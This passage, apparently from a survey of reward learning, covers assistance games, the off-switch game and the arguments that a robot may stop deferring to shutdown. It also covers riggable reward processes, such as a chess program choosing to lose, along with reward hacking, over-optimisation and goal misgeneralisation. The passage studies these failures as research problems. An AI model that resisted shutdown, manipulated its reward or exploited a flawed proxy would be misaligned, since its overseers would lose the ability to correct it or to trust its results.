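In all of these methods, the person finishes giving information before the machine plans. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed this separation in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward. That reward depends on parameters θ that only the human knows at the start. Both try to maximise

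J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the assistant, and a_H and a_R are their actions at step t. The assistant's policy can use everything that has happened so far but not θ itself.

Because the assistant's score depends on θ, learning about θ can raise that score, and we can compute by how much in the lava example. If the robot asks Alice and she answers correctly, it takes the safe route when the weight is −2 and the short route otherwise. Its average return is then (−9 − 5 + 1) / 3, or about −4.33, compared with −5 without asking. The robot should therefore ask if asking reduces its return by less than about 0.67. A robot that already knew the weight would gain nothing by asking.

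The human also has a reason to teach. To show a robot where the pans go, someone might carry one slowly across the kitchen, although she would normally slide it onto the nearest shelf. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer that she likes walking slowly. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), earlier work showed that in an optimal pair of strategies, the human chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot interprets them accordingly.

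### The off-switch argument

The same reasoning suggests why a machine might let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot considers an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

If the human knows U and chooses rationally, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. Suppose U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and deferring is worth 6, because the human blocks the action when U is −10.

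However, people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which beats acting immediately only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, e has to be below 5%. When a good action gains as much as a harmful one loses, deferring is better than acting immediately if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot's action is to be harmful.

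*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain about the reward has little reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, and even that may not be enough.

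### When deference ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this kind of deference is temporary, an argument he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human's response carries information. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it gains nothing by letting them intervene. This is true even if it is still uncertain about the reward, because it can maximise the average of the remaining candidates. If no answer from Alice could change the probabilities of the three lava weights, the robot would take the short route whatever she said.

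A robot no longer needs supervision if its beliefs converge on R*, as a common reply points out, but they may not. The household robot that was wrong about the yoghurt shelf, for example, only became more confident in its mistake.

Ryan Carey raised a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). He constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The same can happen on the short route with a single lava cell, which is worth −7, −5 or −3 under the three candidates and so beats the safe route under all of them. If Alice shouts "stop" because the true weight is −20, no candidate explains the order, and the robot has to treat it as a mistake.

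If the robot gave even a small probability to a weight of −20, Alice's shout would raise that probability. But a wider range of weights wouldn't help a robot that has no feature for what she objects to, because it still couldn't represent her reward. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues therefore studied how a robot might detect that its model is faulty, for instance because a person's orders look implausibly irrational under every candidate reward. They suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. Carey wanted shutdown to rely on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

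Both proposals are sensible, but in both the robot obeys because of an added rule, not because it is uncertain about the reward. The off-switch argument is therefore better support for machines that ask useful questions while learning than for machines that remain under control when their model of people is wrong.

### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game *Minecraft*, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's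 next actions separately, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

The AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house when paired with a simulated builder and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. When AssistanceZero built walls too high and the person broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

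The choice of behavioural model also mattered here. A simulated builder that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions very poorly and finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, whereas people finished 80%. Models trained to copy five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a mixture of copying and planning, which predicted people's actions and matched their building speed fairly well.

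The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain which of a very large number of goals the human has. It doesn't address Carey's objection, since the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and the reward always counted correct blocks. In one variation, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks to reduce noise. They warn that this incentive might lead an assistant to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

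Most problems still cannot be solved exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves the full game for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and gives efficient learning algorithms for both the human and the assistant. Their guarantee is relative to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable performance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

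### Influencing the answer

A machine that learns its reward while acting can also affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. Whichever parent the child asks first determines which reward counts. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask.

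Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over possible outcomes. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the reward but not alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a chess program plays White and is rewarded if White wins, or plays Black and is rewarded if Black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward is still 50% likely, so this isn't rigging, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

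In the experiment, agents trained on a small grid with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the correct reward was whatever the mother would say.

- When the agent knew the mother would say "banker", it still walked to her and back before taking the money, for a return of 9.5. Going straight there would have earned 9.9.
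- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent never asked. Without an answer, its reward was the average of the two, so it took the money and valued this at 4.9. Its true return was −0.1, when fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.
- When each parent's answer was independent and equally likely to be either career, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but truly earned 2.45 on average. Asking the mother would have earned 5.0.

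Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down in an hour can write its own. It gains nothing by doing this if the instruction refers instead to the reward the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. On the grid, agents with this kind of counterfactual reward avoided all three mistakes.

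Assistance games provide some of this protection because θ is fixed before the game starts, so the assistant can learn about it but not change it. But real preferences can change in response to what a machine does, and people's answers depend on how it asks. If the assistant's behavioural model leaves out the effect of a leading question, the assistant will mistake that effect for a preference.

The protection also conflicts with correcting a machine later. Armstrong and colleagues observe that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

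## Recovered rewards that track the wrong features

A machine that hedges across candidate rewards, or asks a person to choose between them, still depends on the features those rewards use. Suppose a commuter likes quiet streets, and the quiet streets in her part of town have trees. A reward for quiet and a reward for trees predict her recorded routes equally well. If the recovered reward R-hat favors trees, a planner searching the whole city will send her down the leafiest road, which may be a noisy six-lane boulevard.

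The trees are a spurious feature, one that was correlated in the data with what the person wanted but wasn't what she wanted. Better data from the same environment can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity that comes from the dynamics. A few trips on which she chose a quiet, treeless street over a noisy, leafy one would be enough. But the recordings may not include any such trips, and the recovered reward can fit the data well either way.

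### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers produced good and bad attempts by adding noise to a well-trained policy, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

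| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was at fault, because it scored the bad policies above the good ones. In the Feeding task, it gave the bad policies 277 and the good ones 124. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where the learned reward does well on held-out data but optimising it leads to poor results under the true reward.

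In Feeding, almost every attempt approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, but it should have used the absolute distance. The two distances are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, the data contained a slight correlation between fast joints and high reward. The resulting weight on speed was small and did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the trained policy spun the arm so fast that speed dominated the learned reward.

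The researchers then looked for what makes misidentification worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher but didn't help on Feeding, where the reward depends on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. When preferences were noisy, the reward models' accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In a separate comparison, hiding the food from the reward model cut success in Feeding from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the food hidden too.

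More data, a larger network and perfect preferences did not fix the poor performance on Itch Scratching. Performance improved dramatically only when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had scratched. The original inputs already contained all the information needed to compute this, but the network relied on simpler correlations.

### Training a new policy from scratch

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training comparisons, so they contain the same coincidences. If the spoon approaches from the front in every recording, measuring accuracy on more such recordings doesn't test how R-hat scores a spoon that approaches from behind the head.

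Training a new policy on R-hat is a more demanding test. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to methods that train a reward and a policy together. In these methods, a "sampler" policy generates behaviour, someone compares pieces of it, the algorithm updates the reward, and the sampler trains on the new version. Researchers usually report the sampler's performance. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the final reward and used it to train a "relearner", a policy that started from random behaviour.

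On the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, the researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled sampler generates mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. Fu and colleagues had noticed a similar loss of signal in AIRL.

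Unlike a held-out accuracy check, a relearner tests R-hat on the clumsy early states that a skilled sampler no longer visits, and it seeks out high reward wherever R-hat assigns it. The sampler's good behaviour may also come partly from earlier versions of the reward, which the relearner never trains on.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in one room. The samplers spent most of their time there, so the data included little from the other room, and a single reward network could assign that room spuriously high values. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so the usual evaluation would not have detected the difference.

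McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple, and extra sampler training did not cause this damage in another small grid. A reward that passes a retraining test may also still fail when training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct faulty rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in all three, but the glucose policy deteriorated when training ran for much longer than it had during the correction.

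### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward being optimised, often called the proxy, keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can answer a prompt in three ways:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
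| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious score that is very high for C. Since C is rare, the proxy looks reasonable on ordinary answers. Suppose we use best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1, the average true quality is 0.74. With n = 4 it is 0.84, because we usually end up with A. With n = 100 it is only 0.47, because C appears at least once 87% of the time. The average proxy reward still rises, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

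Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve for language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold reward closely followed

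best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gains and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/4β, so halving β doubles the best achievable result. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then the gold reward keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, even though answers stop improving beyond some length.

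Optimising a proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of optimisation makes it harmful. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on when the true reward rises steadily, falls at once, or falls and later recovers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

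Training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well.

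### How far more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the original policy, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws exceeds the average by only about √(2 log m) standard deviations. When data is the limit, this formula implies that doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Once K is much larger than log M, further optimisation mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

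Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fit about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. The researchers haven't yet tested the formula with human labels or by training policies, since their experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers.

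New comparisons are more useful when they include the optimised policy's own answers. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds in every round, splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

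The failure can still be severe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Varied demonstrators and an invariance penalty

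Different people's data are unlikely to share all the same coincidences. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, used this to improve maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and AIRL. Their method keeps each source of demonstrations separate and penalises features whose best weight differs between sources. In the maximum-entropy version, the penalty for each source is

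‖average features in its demonstrations − expected features under the model‖²

Suppose two commuters both prefer quiet streets, but only one commuter's quiet streets have trees. Unlike trees, quiet can have the same weight for both commuters, so the penalty steers the network towards quiet.

On a grid with three routes to the goal, where most demonstrations took the same one, the ordinary method overfitted to the data and partly failed to recover a useful reward. The penalised reward accounted for all three routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues also recovered rewards for five simulated robots, changed physical properties such as mass and friction, and trained new policies from scratch. Across different changes in body mass, the penalty improved AIRL's results for three robots and did not worsen them for the other two.

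They chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot and reported the best three settings, which probably makes the method look better than it is. They varied the robot demonstrations by adding noise to trained policies, which is a poor substitute for using people with different habits. The penalty is also based on the assumption that everyone shares a goal, so it may discard something that only some of them care about.

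The penalty does little if the sources are too similar, such as two commuters from the same leafy suburb. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that the standard form of this penalty can then stay small even when the model relies on spurious features.

An engineer can instead create the variation deliberately. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a feature for being near a laptop, which started out close to a cup. From corrections to the arm's movements, every model tested learned to respond to the area around both objects. When the data included moving the laptop away, a model that represents relations between objects learned roughly the right feature. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose environments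 that reveal different things about the reward, then collect low-effort feedback in each. They report substantially lower regret than a method that spreads the same budget uniformly, including in environments held out from training.

### Causal reward models

Answer length is a well-known spurious feature in language models. The ideal remedy would be to compare each answer with a copy that differs only in length, but such copies are hard to write. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trains the reward to be statistically independent of length or another specified factor. Independence is necessary but not sufficient, as the paper acknowledges, because a reward model that gave every answer a random score would also be independent of length.

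*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial comparisons to the training data. In some pairs, the answers differ mainly in one quality that should matter, and the better answer is labelled as preferred. In other pairs, neither answer addresses the question, and the pair is labelled a tie. If the model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties train it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

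A third method, CausalRM, separates a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that CausalRM's average reward for answers to mathematical problems hardly changed across groups of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

This shows that the method removed a known bias, which is easier than finding the right features. Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation in direct training and might have made it worse. Optimisation may still exploit factors that the designer has not identified.

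### Ensembles

Ensembles apply the earlier idea of hedging across rewards to neural networks by training several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be similar for familiar answers and to differ for unfamiliar ones, so optimisation can use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) credits both rules to Thomas Coste and colleagues, who tested them in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such conservative rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy.

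Eisenstein et al. (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than single models but did not eliminate reward hacking. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But sometimes all the members made the same mistake, and then no way of combining their scores helped.

Averaging several models reduces error less when the models share mistakes. If the errors of five models are independent, averaging cuts their variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Five networks trained on the same front-on approaches may all make the mistake of rewarding moving the spoon behind the head.

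### Penalties for leaving the data

If R-hat is unreliable far from its training data, we can penalise a policy for going there. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the original language model, which keeps the two close. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not they used a penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

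Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots, using a learned discriminator to estimate how far the policy had strayed from the reward's training data. Performance got even worse because the discriminator gave the policy something else to exploit. They still think other versions of the idea might work.

Even a penalty that works perfectly limits what a machine can achieve. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy within a KL divergence of K can improve the true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so doubling the maximum improvement requires four times the divergence. That limit may be acceptable for a chatbot whose ordinary answers are already decent, but it is a bigger problem for a machine that should do much better than the people it learned from.

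### Concept extrapolation

Concept extrapolation is an attempt to work out how a concept should apply when features that used to occur together no longer do. Stuart Armstrong was focusing on it at the company Aligned AI when he discussed it in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The company's algorithm, ACE, uses labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new environment to search for several reward functions that fit the training labels but differ on the new data. The machine can then pursue a compromise between them or ask a person which one is right.

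In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training and in a random place afterwards. ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.13% |
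| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the right reward | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two pictures, which is very little feedback for the improvement. However, the results are a company's measurements of its own proprietary algorithm, and the paper gives little detail on how ACE finds its candidates. After the choice, the ACE agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new environment, and the paper describes no such training for the standard agent. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the right reward from the benefit of extra training.

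The results show that the approach can work when there are two obvious candidates and a picture is enough to tell them apart. The paper's claim that the approach could scale to a full solution goes well beyond this evidence. A concept such as honesty may extend to a new situation in many ways, and people may disagree about which is right.

### Inspecting a learned reward

None of these remedies guarantees the right features, so it makes sense to examine R-hat before using it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell applied three techniques to rewards computed from images:

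- Gradient saliency measures how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly.
- Occlusion hides one region of the image at a time and records the effect on the reward.
- Counterfactual inputs are images made by hand, including ones that might never occur naturally, to test a specific guess about what the reward responds to.

Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, although counterfactual inputs take longer to make. On one grid, the maps showed that the learned reward responded to the picture after a move and hardly at all to the one before it, which suggested that the network computed the reward in an unexpected way.

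Potential shaping can hide what a reward function rewards, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a reward function into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it. They found the simplified versions were often much easier to understand.

For language models, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can often name. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that engineers can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features related to safety. But naming a feature doesn't show that it determines the score. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found a feature that responds to mathematical symbols, but doesn't claim that this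 feature causes the model's reasoning.

Inspection can also miss errors that appear only in unfamiliar situations. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure how far rewards learned from noisy and noise-free preferences were from the true reward. The rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to it on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the states that trained policies visited. Similarly, a saliency map for the feeding robot would look right on any image with the spoon in front of the face, since the reward should depend on the distance to the mouth. Someone would find the error only if they thought to test a spoon behind the head.

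## Policies that pursue something other than the recovered reward

Suppose the feeding robot's designers test R-hat everywhere, even behind the head, and find that it matches the true reward exactly. They then train a policy on it and get excellent results. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. R-hat is right in every situation.
2. The policy scores highly on R-hat in training.
3. So the policy will pursue R-hat in new conditions.

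The conclusion doesn't follow, because training uses only the rewards for situations that occur in training. A second reward function could agree with R-hat in all those situations and be its exact opposite everywhere else. Training on it with the same random numbers would produce the same policy, with identical weights. That policy can't pursue both rewards in new situations, so R-hat's accuracy there can't determine the policy's behaviour.

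The argument holds only if we also assume that either training includes situations in which the intended goal and rival goals call for different actions, or the training algorithm favours the intended goal over rival goals that score just as well. If neither is true, the policy may stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

### Coins, cheese and keys

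The early experiments used simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then changed one thing about the levels. One game was CoinRun, on which Armstrong and colleagues later tested ACE. Its reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, so it was correct wherever the coin was.

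| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

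The CoinRun agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, because it was mostly running into the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that their standard agent's small lead over a player that just moves right may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

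Maze II is a weaker example, since a reward for yellow lines doesn't determine whether a yellow gem is better than a red line. Keys and Chests is more troubling because the agent earned reward only for opening chests, yet it kept collecting keys in test levels where half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been a good strategy when keys were scarce, and it brought more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did. Occasionally the agent even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

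More varied training helped, but the amount of variation needed differed between games. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

The algorithm in these experiments trains an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through it in all 114 cases. So even a critic that predicted the true reward perfectly might not produce an actor that pursues it.

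### Correct feedback in other settings

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and the system could do the intended task there after a little extra tuning. An agent that simply breaks down in new conditions does not meet this definition.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the penalties and stop.

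In another case, the agent's own improvement caused the distribution shift. The agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less.

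Shah and colleagues also found the problem without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When then given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?"

In a fourth case, the fault could lie in either the policy or the reward. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, because few of its training questions were harmful. But the people comparing its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the harmful answer.

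These experiments show that correct rewards can produce policies with the wrong goals. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because researchers designed many of the examples to show it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training against the worst level

If rare situations separate the intended goal from its rivals, one remedy is to find those situations and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when this succeeds. Their environment consists of many levels, such as different maze layouts, and the policy can see which level it is in. There is a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner. They classify levels by what the proxy rewards:

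- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one.
- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are like this, for a small enough C.

A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing. Returns range from 0 to 1.

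Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops at one whose return is within some ε of the highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC of true return there.

For example, suppose α is 0.1%, ε is 0.01, β is 90% and C is 0.5. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in 99.9% of training levels. Even if it scores zero in the rest, its average is at most 0.001 below the best. That is less than ε, so training may still produce this policy. In deployment, the mouse can lose more than 0.45. If α is zero, this can happen even when training maximises reward perfectly.

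The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where an adversary chooses the levels:

min over π of max over Λ of E[ max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) ]

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the average is over levels drawn from the adversary's distribution Λ. Because the policy can see the level, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. In the example, the mouse that runs to the corner has a regret above 0.5 in some level, so it fails the standard of 0.01 however rare that level is in training.

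PAGAR also minimises the largest regret, but its adversary chooses among rewards, whereas here the reward is fixed and the adversary chooses the level. Using regret matters because an adversary that instead looked for the level with the lowest return could settle on a maze with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Regret in such a maze is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

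The guarantee weakens when the policy can't fully observe its level. Two levels may look identical but need opposite actions, so every policy has some regret on a mixture of them. If the adversary concentrates on that mixture, the agent has no incentive to reduce smaller regrets on other levels.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, where reaching the dish was the proxy. The third game was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested with none.

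The standard method, domain randomisation, samples training levels from a fixed mixture. Policies trained this way misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The researchers compared it with two methods that store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. One can only replay levels it has already sampled, while the other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them.

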